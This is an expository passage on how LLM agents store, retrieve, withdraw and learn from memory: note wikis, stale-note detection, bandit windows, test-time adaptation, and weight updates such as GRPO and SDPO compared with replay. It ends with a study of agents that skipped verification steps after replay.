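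The type of question matters at least as much. One test used 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents. Answers that used a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search alone. On another legal task, where a single file often contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. In a third case, the agents copied the material into new pages without condensing it, and ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes became a wiki of 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

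The instructions for dreaming affect what the wiki keeps. In a task about contracts, agents writing to one shared table overwrote each other's entries, and briefs based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failures and revised the instructions to give each contract its own page, with its terms quoted word for word. According to Lorica, the rebuilt wiki contained all 57 facts.

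*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) disputes the need for so much preparation. In Kumar's experiments, an agent that could search its own event log and query it as a database matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. Dreaming added nothing over the logs when the model was strong. He argues this is because a system that condenses its experience in advance has to guess what later tasks will need. Mem0, for example, uses a model to extract short facts from each conversation and later searches only those facts. An agent that searches the original log can decide what to condense once it knows the question.

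Kumar published this for Hatchery, a vendor, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Still, his results agree with most of Anthropic's. Search alone did better than the wiki alone on the Stainless documents, and it was enough when the answer was in one file. Preparation seems worthwhile when an answer depends on many documents and similar questions recur.

### When the right note never reaches the agent

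Most systems retrieve notes by similarity, as CIPHER does. They often compare the vectors for the current task, $q$, and a saved entry, $m$, by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The harness adds the $k$ most similar entries to the context.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to rename the field `email` to `address`. The store contains two relevant notes, the rule about generated files and "To rename a field, replace the old name in every file". The renaming note resembles the request much more closely because both mention renaming a field, while the rule mentions neither fields nor names. With $k = 1$, the agent receives only the renaming note and edits the generated file by hand again. A larger $k$ would also retrieve the rule, until the store held enough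 notes about renaming to fill all $k$ places.

Retrieving notes too early can cause the same failure. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six memory entries before it saw each task. The agent received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions (26%) when one was available. A coding agent would do better to search its notes again when it opens a file, because the file's first line contains the words missing from the request.

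Loading a note at the start of every session means the agent doesn't have to search for it or even know it exists. But the note also uses up context in every session, and any error in it reaches every session too. 机器之心 reports that, according to Claude Code's documentation, agents also follow long instruction files less reliably. Anthropic therefore keeps the text loaded at the start of each session short. Dreaming moves details into other files and leaves links to them, so the opening lines of the memory file serve as an index. The agent must then follow the right link, which is easier than guessing what to search for, but it can still choose the wrong one.

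### How errors spread through memory

An agent can also rely too heavily on what it retrieves, copying an old attempt because it looks right. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this tendency experience-following: the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. Experience-following is why saved successes help, but it also causes two problems.

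In error propagation, the agent copies a mistake from a stored attempt and then saves its own attempt as another example. The next search finds two records of the same mistake, so it looks like established practice. In misaligned experience replay, the stored attempt resembles the new task but is a poor guide to it. For example, a team may generate `user_model.py` from a specification but maintain `user_views.py` by hand. An agent that applies the correct procedure for the first file to the second wastes time or does damage.

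The study limited both problems by controlling which records enter and leave the store. Under selective addition, the agent saves an attempt only if an evaluator rates it highly enough. Combined deletion removes records that the agent seldom retrieves or that have repeatedly led to poor results. Tracking results can catch a misleading record that was correct when the agent saved it. Across three agents with different tasks, the two policies together improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over the baseline policies. They also helped when the mix of tasks changed and when memory was limited.

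Notes kept as files need the same care, because old decisions, duplicates and speculation gradually pile up in them. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes this problem and recommends keeping approved instructions, lasting information and temporary working notes apart. A store that only grows can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test in which, after the facts had changed, an agent that only added entries scored 0.21 and an agent without memory scored 0.31.

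Deleting a bad rule may not be enough to get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how it can return:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

When a saved rule is wrong, the attempts it influences join the records from which the agent later draws lessons, and a new lesson can repeat the error. If a false rule had led our agent to edit generated files by hand in twenty sessions, a developer could delete the rule, but the twenty transcripts would remain. A later review might see hand edits followed by passing tests and write the same rule again. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but associations don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

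Anti-Persistence keeps trajectories and outcomes but no lasting rules. For each task, the agent retrieves old attempts and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. The guidance can copy actions that worked, set out a higher-level plan or warn against past mistakes. The system chooses among these options by how well they worked on similar tasks, giving recent results more weight and penalizing extra model calls. It discards any guidance when the task ends.

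The researchers ran ten rounds of learning on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated shop) and ScienceWorld (a science simulation), then tested the agents on tasks not used for learning. The table gives the average success rate across the three benchmarks, in percent.

| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a basic agent) | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
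| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Rules and summaries | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Adding rules to trajectories removed almost all of the benefit for Llama, the weakest of the three models, but helped Gemma slightly. Trajectories alone beat rules alone with every model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found the reverse on web tasks. The two teams wrote their rules differently and used different models. A faulty rule also had more chances to do damage over ten rounds of learning than in a single pass through a series of tasks.

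Anti-Persistence outperforms plain trajectories, but discarding rules may not be the reason, because the method also adapts its guidance to each task. Since it keeps every attempt, including those that went wrong under bad guidance, the agent can still repeat an old mistake from its records.

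## Adapting to an unfamiliar or changing environment

An agent that starts work on an unfamiliar website has no notes about it, so it has to explore to learn how the site works. What it learns stays true until the site changes. If the owner redesigns the site after the agent has used it for months, some of the agent's many notes will be wrong. The agent then has to explore the new design and also work out which notes to stop using.

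### Matching the local format

*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers environments that are new but stable. In its example, an agent books a flight on a travel site it has never seen. The agent may try to click "Search" when the button is labelled "Go". Even if it finds the button, it may expect a list of flights when the click opens a calendar. The paper treats the wrong label and the wrong expectation as separate problems and proposes a remedy for each.

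Their remedy for wrong labels makes the model more likely to use the words on the page. A language model scores each possible next token $v$ by multiplying its hidden state $h$, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a vector $w_v$ that belongs to the token. The method adds an adaptation vector $\delta$ to the hidden state:

$$\text{score}(v) = (h + \delta) \cdot w_v.$$

The vector starts at zero. Before each action, the model predicts every token in its context from the tokens before it, and the method takes one small step that reduces the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$:

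$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, 0.1 in the experiments. Working out the gradient shows what the step does. If the next token in the context is $y$ and the model gave each token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, then

$$-\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = w_y - \sum_v p(v)\,w_v.$$

The vector therefore moves towards tokens that appear in the context and away from those the model wrongly predicted. Suppose the model gives "Search" a probability of 0.6 and "Go" 0.4, and the vector raises the score of "Go" by 1 relative to "Search". The odds of "Go" against "Search" change from 0.4 : 0.6 to 1.09 : 0.6, so the probability of "Go" rises to 0.64.

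One step adds about 3% to the response time. The model's weights stay fixed, and the method resets the vector to zero at the end of each episode, so the agent adapts within a task but carries nothing over to the next one.

### Exploring before the first task

The remedy for wrong expectations is to try the site out before any user needs it. It has four steps:

1. A model reads a short description of the site and invents ten users with different aims, such as a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens if they search without choosing a date.
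2. For each invented user, an agent explores the site for up to 30 actions, with instructions to try things it has not tried yet.
3. After each action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a rule, such as "Clicking 'Go' on the main page opens a calendar".
4. A reasoning model removes trivial and repeated rules. The harness adds the rest to the agent's context for every later task on that site.

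The table gives percentage success rates for the open model Qwen2.5-14B. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns, and Tau-Bench simulates customer service. Exploration does not apply to Tau-Bench, which has no fixed rules about how actions change the state.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Adaptation vector | Exploration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 17.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
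| BFCLv3 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Tau-Bench, airline | 21.6 | 25.2 | – | – |
| Tau-Bench, shop | 43.3 | 44.9 | – | – |

With the stronger model GPT-4.1, exploration raised the BFCLv3 score from 55.5% to 64.0%. On WebArena, its effect varied from site to site.

| WebArena site | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop | 187 | 37% | 33% |
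| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
| Reddit (forum) | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The paper's headline result is the gain on tasks that span several sites, but this amounts to only about ten extra tasks. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's overall success rate rose from 30% to 35%, but weighting the per-site results by number of tasks gives 33.8% without exploration and 34.6% with it. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for Qwen and GPT-4o mini to within one percentage point, so GPT-4.1's overall gain may be closer to one point than five. GPT-4o mini improved from 12% to 18%, and reached 19% when it explored and wrote the rules itself, so it did not need a stronger model's help to improve.

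The researchers suggest that exploration does little on sites that already behave as the model predicts, where the extra rules only lengthen the context. Exploring one site also took about 7 million tokens. That is about 39,000 tokens per task when spread over the 180 GitLab tasks, but too many to justify for a site the agent will visit only twice. The agent also needs a safe place to explore, because on a live shop it might place a real order.

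### Splitting a crowded page into parts

A web page can also be hard for an agent because it combines too many familiar components. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial web pages built from three to eight simple components, such as forms and menus. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 85% of tasks on pages with three components but only 19% on pages with eight, even though the larger pages contained no new types of component.

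Test-Time Environment Decomposition has the agent practise on one part of the page at a time. The agent picks a sub-goal, copies out only the relevant part of the page, and proposes an action. It then grades the sub-goal, the extract and the action. If they pass, it carries out the action and adds a one-sentence summary to its history. Otherwise it tries again, up to a limit.

In one task, the agent had to find how many changes a user called Eric had made to a project on a given day. Without decomposition, it mistook the link "2,320 Commits" for plain text and reported that the task was impossible. With decomposition, it set a sub-goal of opening the project's history and clicked the link.

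On the artificial pages, the agent placed its successful practice steps in its context before attempting the full task. With eight components, the success rate rose from 19% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini. A program tested each practice action in an isolated copy of the page, so the agent did not have to judge its own work.

No such copy was available for WebArena's realistic sites, so the agent graded itself and the researchers used the grades to update its weights. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.1% to 21.0%, compared with 12.5% after the same kind of training on whole pages and 14.8% after training on whole pages with correct grades. Smaller pieces seem to make self-grading more reliable. The agent's grades agreed with human grades at 0.85 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.71 for whole pages.

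The models were scored after practicing on the benchmark's own tasks, without the answers, so these scores do not meet the test-then-train standard. The larger Qwen3-14B improved only from 19.3% to 22.5%, which could be chance. The method is also less necessary for stronger models. Li, Liu and colleagues quote a score of 67.3% for GPT-5.5 on a closely related version of the benchmark.

### How a correct note becomes harmful

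Suppose the team in our example retires its script and starts maintaining the generated files by hand, but nobody removes the files' old first lines. An agent that follows its saved rule about generated files will now change a specification that no longer produces anything. The rule still matches the task, so a similarity search will keep retrieving it.

*SKILL.nb* (2026) tested a real change of this kind by moving 180 GitLab tasks from version 15 to versions 16 and 18.9. The newer versions changed the layout and the order of pages but not what users wanted. Agents that started fresh did better on the newer versions, so those versions were no harder in themselves. Agents that kept their memory from version 15 did worse after the move, except for the paper's own system, so the old memory must have caused the loss.

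Adding the new fact to memory does not solve the problem if the old one stays there too. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements contained the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

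In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the text always included the current fact. Part of the effect may come from the test's invented updates, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated answers often matched what the models had learned in training, which would make the models more likely to repeat them.

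### TEPA: withdrawing notes that stop working

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) ran the test mentioned in the previous section, in which an agent that only added entries to its memory scored lower than one without memory. The test used 50 random versions of a stream of 160 tasks, split into four phases of 40. In each task the agent chooses a tool, and a hidden setting determines which tool works. The setting stays the same in the first phase, changes slightly in the second without making the saved choices wrong, reverses in the third, and returns to its original state in the fourth.

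TEPA stores each lesson under a key, which identifies what the lesson is about, with a value, which is the current claim. In the repository, the key might be "how to change `user_model.py`" and the value "change the specification and run the script". For each note, TEPA counts the outcomes that support it, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates the chance that the note is still valid as

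$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA withdraws a note if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The recent rate matters most for a note with a good record. After ten successes and no failures, $q$ is 0.92, and it would take 25 failures to bring it below 0.3. If the recent rate covers the last three outcomes, two failures are enough to withdraw the note. TEPA moves withdrawn notes to an archive, so the agent no longer retrieves them, and can reinstate one if new evidence supports it.

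The table gives success rates during the reversal, in a simulation and in a version that ran real tools on real data files.

| Treatment of old notes | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Replace a note when a new method succeeds | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Clear the whole memory after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

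Replacing notes did not help because the agent could overwrite the old note only after succeeding with the new tool, and the old note kept leading it to the wrong tool. TEPA can withdraw a note based on failures alone. Its score of 0.95 corresponds to two failures in 40 tasks, mostly just after the reversal. Without the withdrawal step, it scored 0.211.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Suppose the agent retrieves an outdated note with probability $\xi$ and follows it with probability $\eta$, while its other notes raise its success rate by $b$ compared with having no memory. Memory is then a net loss when

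$$\xi\,\eta > b.$$

If the agent retrieves the old note in 80% of tasks and follows it half the time, its other notes must add more than 40 points to compensate.

The reversal tests used a fixed program instead of a language model, so they show what happens when an agent reliably follows its notes. A capable model might abandon a bad note after one error message. In a test with changing user preferences, which also used a fixed program, a version of TEPA that tried out new notes before using them scored 0.910 overall, no better than having no memory. Withdrawing old preferences removed the damage but added no benefit.

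When a real model answered questions about updated facts, TEPA scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for keeping everything. Replacing each fact with its latest version also scored 0.890, because the test gave the agent the new facts instead of requiring it to discover them. TEPA failed on questions that required several linked facts, scoring 0.040, compared with 0.080 for keeping everything.

### Changes that nobody announces

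TEPA can detect a contradiction only between notes with the same key. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, its score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Many real changes also affect notes on other subjects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an agent that plans their commute should infer that they have.

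The STALE benchmark contains 400 cases in which a later remark in a long conversation makes an earlier fact outdated. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, it was correct 92% of the time if the new remark concerned the same fact and 69% if the change followed indirectly. Those figures fell to 30% and 14% when the question took the old fact for granted, as in "Since I ride every day, can you plan my bike maintenance?" An agent could make the same error when a developer asks it to "update the specification as usual".

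Better search would not have fixed most of these errors. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered over half of those incorrectly. When new information arrived, it often found the old entry but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype that searches for affected entries when it saves something new and marks them as outdated. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% without a memory system to 68.0%. It still did poorly on open requests such as "suggest a commute for this week", with 32% and 43% correct.

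*PACMI* (2026) takes a related approach by recording which memories depend on which. In the repository, a link from the script to the rule about generated files would let the agent find the rule when the team retires the script. PACMI also keeps outdated memories as history, since an agent may later have to explain why an old file looks as it does.

### Expiry dates, versions and checks

An agent can also guard against change without waiting for a contradiction. The options below differ in when the agent questions a note.

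| Method | In the repository | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Delete the rule after 90 days | Most rules are still correct on day 90, and some go wrong on day 2 |
| Version label | Save the build tool's version with the rule and distrust the rule after an upgrade | Many upgrades change nothing relevant, and teams change their habits without upgrading |
| Check before use | Confirm that the script exists and still produces the file | Someone has to work out what the rule depends on |
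| Monitoring of results | Drop the rule when work that follows it starts to fail | The agent has to fail first, and some mistakes cause no visible failure |

Checking before use looks like the most promising approach for saved procedures. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes SkillGuard, which extracts a saved skill's testable assumptions, such as that a web address exists or that a setting has a certain default value, and tests them. It ignores other changes in the environment, because most alarms would be false if it flagged every change. In a collection of 49 skills, it found real problems, and 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count. A failed check also shows which line needs repair, so a model does not have to rewrite the whole skill.

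Few agents do any of this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found hardly any systems that look for such changes in advance. Researchers have started to test whether agents notice change at all. *GLOVE* (2026) changes which button is correct in a simulated shop, moves the holes in a grid the agent must cross, and weakens the engine of a simulated car.

### How far back to look

An agent that monitors its results has to decide how many past tasks to count. If it counts too few, it can mistake a run of bad luck for a change, but counting too many can let old successes hide a real decline. A short calculation shows how to balance these risks.

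Suppose a saved method succeeds with probability $p$, and $p$ drifts by $d$ with every task. The agent estimates $p$ by the share of successes over the last $w$ tasks. Chance alone gives this estimate a variance of $p(1-p)/w$. The tasks in the window are also about $w/2$ tasks old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about $dw/2$. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the expected squared error:

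$$E(w) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{w} + \frac{d^2 w^2}{4}.$$

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{p(1-p)}{w^2} + \frac{d^2 w}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w^3 = \frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and a drift of one percentage point per task, $w^3$ is 5,000 and the best window is about 17 tasks.

| Window | Error from chance | Error from lag | Total | Typical size of the error |
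|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 0.0500 | 0.0006 | 0.0506 | 22 points |
| 17 tasks | 0.0147 | 0.0072 | 0.0219 | 15 points |
| 40 tasks | 0.0063 | 0.0400 | 0.0463 | 22 points |

Even with the best window, the agent's estimate is typically off by 15 percentage points. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is only about 4.6 times as long, at 79 tasks, and the typical error falls to 7 points. The calculation assumes gradual change. After a sudden change, such as a software upgrade, the agent should discard the old results if it can tell when the change happened. In TEPA's tests, a longer window for recent results slowed recovery from the reversal.

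Mathematicians have studied the same trade-off in bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among $K$ slot machines with unknown payouts. Regret is the gap between the gambler's expected winnings and those of someone who always knows the best machine at that moment. If the payouts never change, a good strategy keeps regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the payouts change by a total of at most $V$ and proved that the best achievable regret in the worst case is of the order

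$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

apart from a factor that depends weakly on the number of machines. Their strategy forgets everything and starts again after a number of rounds proportional to $(T/V)^{2/3}$. With a steady drift of $d$ per round, $V = dT$, so the interval is proportional to $d^{-2/3}$, just like the best window above. For two machines and $d = 0.01$, their formula gives about 24 rounds. The bound on regret is then proportional to $T$, which means that in an environment that never stops drifting, the losses per task do not shrink with experience.

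The exact method of forgetting matters less. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that regular resets, a sliding window and a gradual discount on old results all achieve regret of the best possible order. But an agent also has to keep trying options it has given up on. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that less random noise lets an agent estimate payouts with fewer trials, but that the agent must still monitor options that may have improved unobserved. If our agent learns that the script is broken and never runs it again, it will not find out that somebody has repaired it. Unlike the gambler, a coding agent can also read the project's change log, where it may learn of the repair without a failed attempt.

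### Training for change in advance

Developers can also train a system to recognise changed conditions, so that it adapts without notes or weight updates during use. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) for a four-legged robot walking on unfamiliar surfaces. A robot that steps onto an oily floor has only a fraction of a second to adjust before it falls, which is too short for trial and error.

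They trained the robot in simulation, in two stages. In the first, the walking policy received eight values compressed from 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including friction, load and motor strength. A real robot has no access to these numbers, so in the second stage the researchers trained an adaptation module to estimate the eight values from the robot's own states and actions over the last half second. For example, if a leg moves further than the motor command should have moved it, the floor may be slippery. On the real robot, all the weights stay fixed while the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the walking policy acts a hundred times a second.

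In simulated tests where conditions could change mid-walk, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 52.1% without the adaptation module and 76.2% when it was given the true conditions. A policy trained to cope with all conditions without identifying them succeeded in 62.4%. A method that collected new data and adjusted to that data succeeded in 41.7%, because the conditions changed faster than it could adapt. The real robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs.

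RMA avoids relying on outdated information because it uses only the last half second of data. This works because half a second of walking provides plenty of evidence about the floor, whereas a coding agent may get one informative result in an hour. The robot also depends on broad training, which Kumar and colleagues state should cover the range of situations it will meet. It still handled some situations that were missing from its training, such as stairs, which it walked down in 70% of trials.

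Web agents can benefit from varied training too. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreates three web environments in six versions each, with designs from different eras of the internet. Agents that read pages as text became brittle after training on a single version. The paper's method of training across several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7% and another's from 0.7% to 27.0%.

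## Updating weights during use, and how it compares with notes

Training on varied websites or floors happens before release, but an agent can also train on its own work afterward. This stores what it learns in its weights, so the harness doesn't have to retrieve it later.

### A small adapter on a fixed model

A language model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

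$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers in $B$ and $A$. At a rank of 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as $W$.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a system that trains an adapter while the agent is in use:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a program scores the attempt.
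2. The system stores the attempt and its score in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough attempts, a separate processor draws a random batch from it and adjusts the adapter slightly.
4. The server that runs the model loads the new adapter without stopping, and later requests use it.
5. The system deletes an attempt after a set number of updates, because the agent that made it behaved differently from the current one.

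Updating weights during use relies on one agent's latest attempts and changes only that deployment, unlike a retraining cycle. In our repository, the adapter might make the agent more likely to read a file's first line before editing, even if its notes don't include that instruction.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the agent attempt one task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If the $k$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

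$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts to rename a field pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones.

A limit keeps one batch from changing the model too much. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

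$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,A_i\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. These are the limits that Mirtaheri and colleagues use. Once a token from a good attempt has become 28% more likely, making it more likely still brings no further benefit.

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of groups. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces the pointless steps of a successful attempt along with the useful ones. A deployed agent may not be able to produce a group at all. Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO because their setting allows only one attempt at each situation.

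### SDPO: imitating one's own hindsight

A model can often identify its mistake once the feedback is in its context. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), which uses this ability to train the model. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers the question, then the teacher, with the answer and the feedback in its context, computes its own probability for each token of the answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

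In their example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct for the request as worded, and the user replies "Don't include n". For each possible token $v$ at position $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that point. With invented probabilities, the calculation after `range(1, n` looks like this:

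| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |

The training step makes the closing bracket more likely. It barely affects the rest of the answer, where the two sets of predictions agree. The full loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

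The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ follow the student's slowly, which keeps training stable. When the environment returns only a score, a successful attempt at the same question can serve as the feedback.

On 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO can also learn from error messages before the model's first success. On problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. But SDPO depends on the quality of the model's hindsight, and with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

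### The Apple and UC San Diego comparison

Researchers had mostly tested notes and weight updates on different tasks, so the gains were hard to compare. Mirtaheri and colleagues, from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested both under the same conditions. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in the xarray software library, writing code to operate file-management apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory and repairing faulty queries to a financial database. Within each environment, every method used the same five random task orders.

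The context route used records of earlier attempts instead of written notes. After each task, the harness saved the agent's actions, the environment's responses and the outcome, and replayed them before the next task. The researchers tested four policies for managing these records. Each policy saved either the best attempt of every round or only successes, and when the space was full, it either dropped the oldest record or stopped adding new ones. They tested each policy, as well as no replay, with fixed weights, GRPO and SDPO. This gave 14 ways to adapt and one baseline, which had fixed weights and no replay.

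The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five orders. "Replay" refers to the best replay policy overall, which saved only successes and stopped saving when full.

| Environment | Tasks | No adaptation | SDPO | GRPO | Replay | Replay and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 22 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File apps | 21 | 57.7 | 44.8 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
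| Laboratory | 22 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 44 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean of the four | | 28.8 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Replay alone added 20.6 points, GRPO alone added 8.2, and the two together added 22.8. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the agent partly learned the same things from both. The combination's small lead over replay alone varied across the five orders. It was 6.7 points in one and under 3 points in three others, and replay alone was slightly ahead in the fifth.

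The evidence that GRPO helps is stronger when the replayed records are worse. Under the policy that also saved failures and stopped saving when full, the score was 43.5% with fixed weights and 49.8% with GRPO, and GRPO improved the result in all 20 pairings of environment and order. SDPO raised the mean under two replay policies and lowered it under the other two.

We can't tell from these figures which update rule is better, because SDPO had 48 attempts and three training steps per task, while GRPO had 32 attempts and eight steps. The comparison between replay and GRPO is fairer because both had the same number of attempts.

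When the researchers removed either the adapter or the saved records from finished agents, neither accounted for the whole gain alone. On the software library, one agent with both solved 43.8% of the tasks it had trained on. It solved 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its saved records. Because the agent had already seen these tasks, the scores measure what it retained.

### Why replay led the agent to skip checks

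Replay worked largely by reducing repeated exploration. With old records in its context, the agent searched the software library less, surveyed the laboratory less often, and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Its attempts, including the successful ones, became shorter.

The agent also began to skip steps that the new task needed. Documentation stays the same across tasks, but different queries return different rows, so a record of an earlier query can't show whether a new one is correct. On the database tasks, the agent with replay increasingly submitted its answer without running any test queries. On the last task in one task sequence, it did so in all 16 attempts, while the unadapted agent and the agent with GRPO alone always ran a query first. All three agents failed that task because the grader expected the rows to be sorted in a way that the instructions didn't mention.

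Adding GRPO brought back much of the checking while lookups stayed low. Test queries on the database declined at first, as with replay alone, then recovered towards the level of the unadapted agent. On the software library, the agent more often ran the same test before and after an edit. One task in the file-app environment was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt with replay alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. In an attempt with both replay and GRPO, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. Out of 16 attempts with each method, 10 succeeded with replay alone and all 16 with both.

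A plausible explanation is that a replayed record shows the agent a shortcut to an answer but doesn't penalize it for using the shortcut where it doesn't fit. GRPO scores attempts made with those records in the context. When the shortcut fails on the current task and a more careful attempt succeeds, training makes the shortcut less likely. SDPO's teacher instead relies on the context, so it may pass the same shortcuts on to the student.

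Mirtaheri and colleagues present this as an interpretation. To test it, they would need to force or forbid the checks and see whether the success rate changes. In the electricity example, the agent had the right amount before it checked, so the check did not correct its answer. The study also didn't test whether a written instruction to run a query before submitting would have had the same effect with much less compute.

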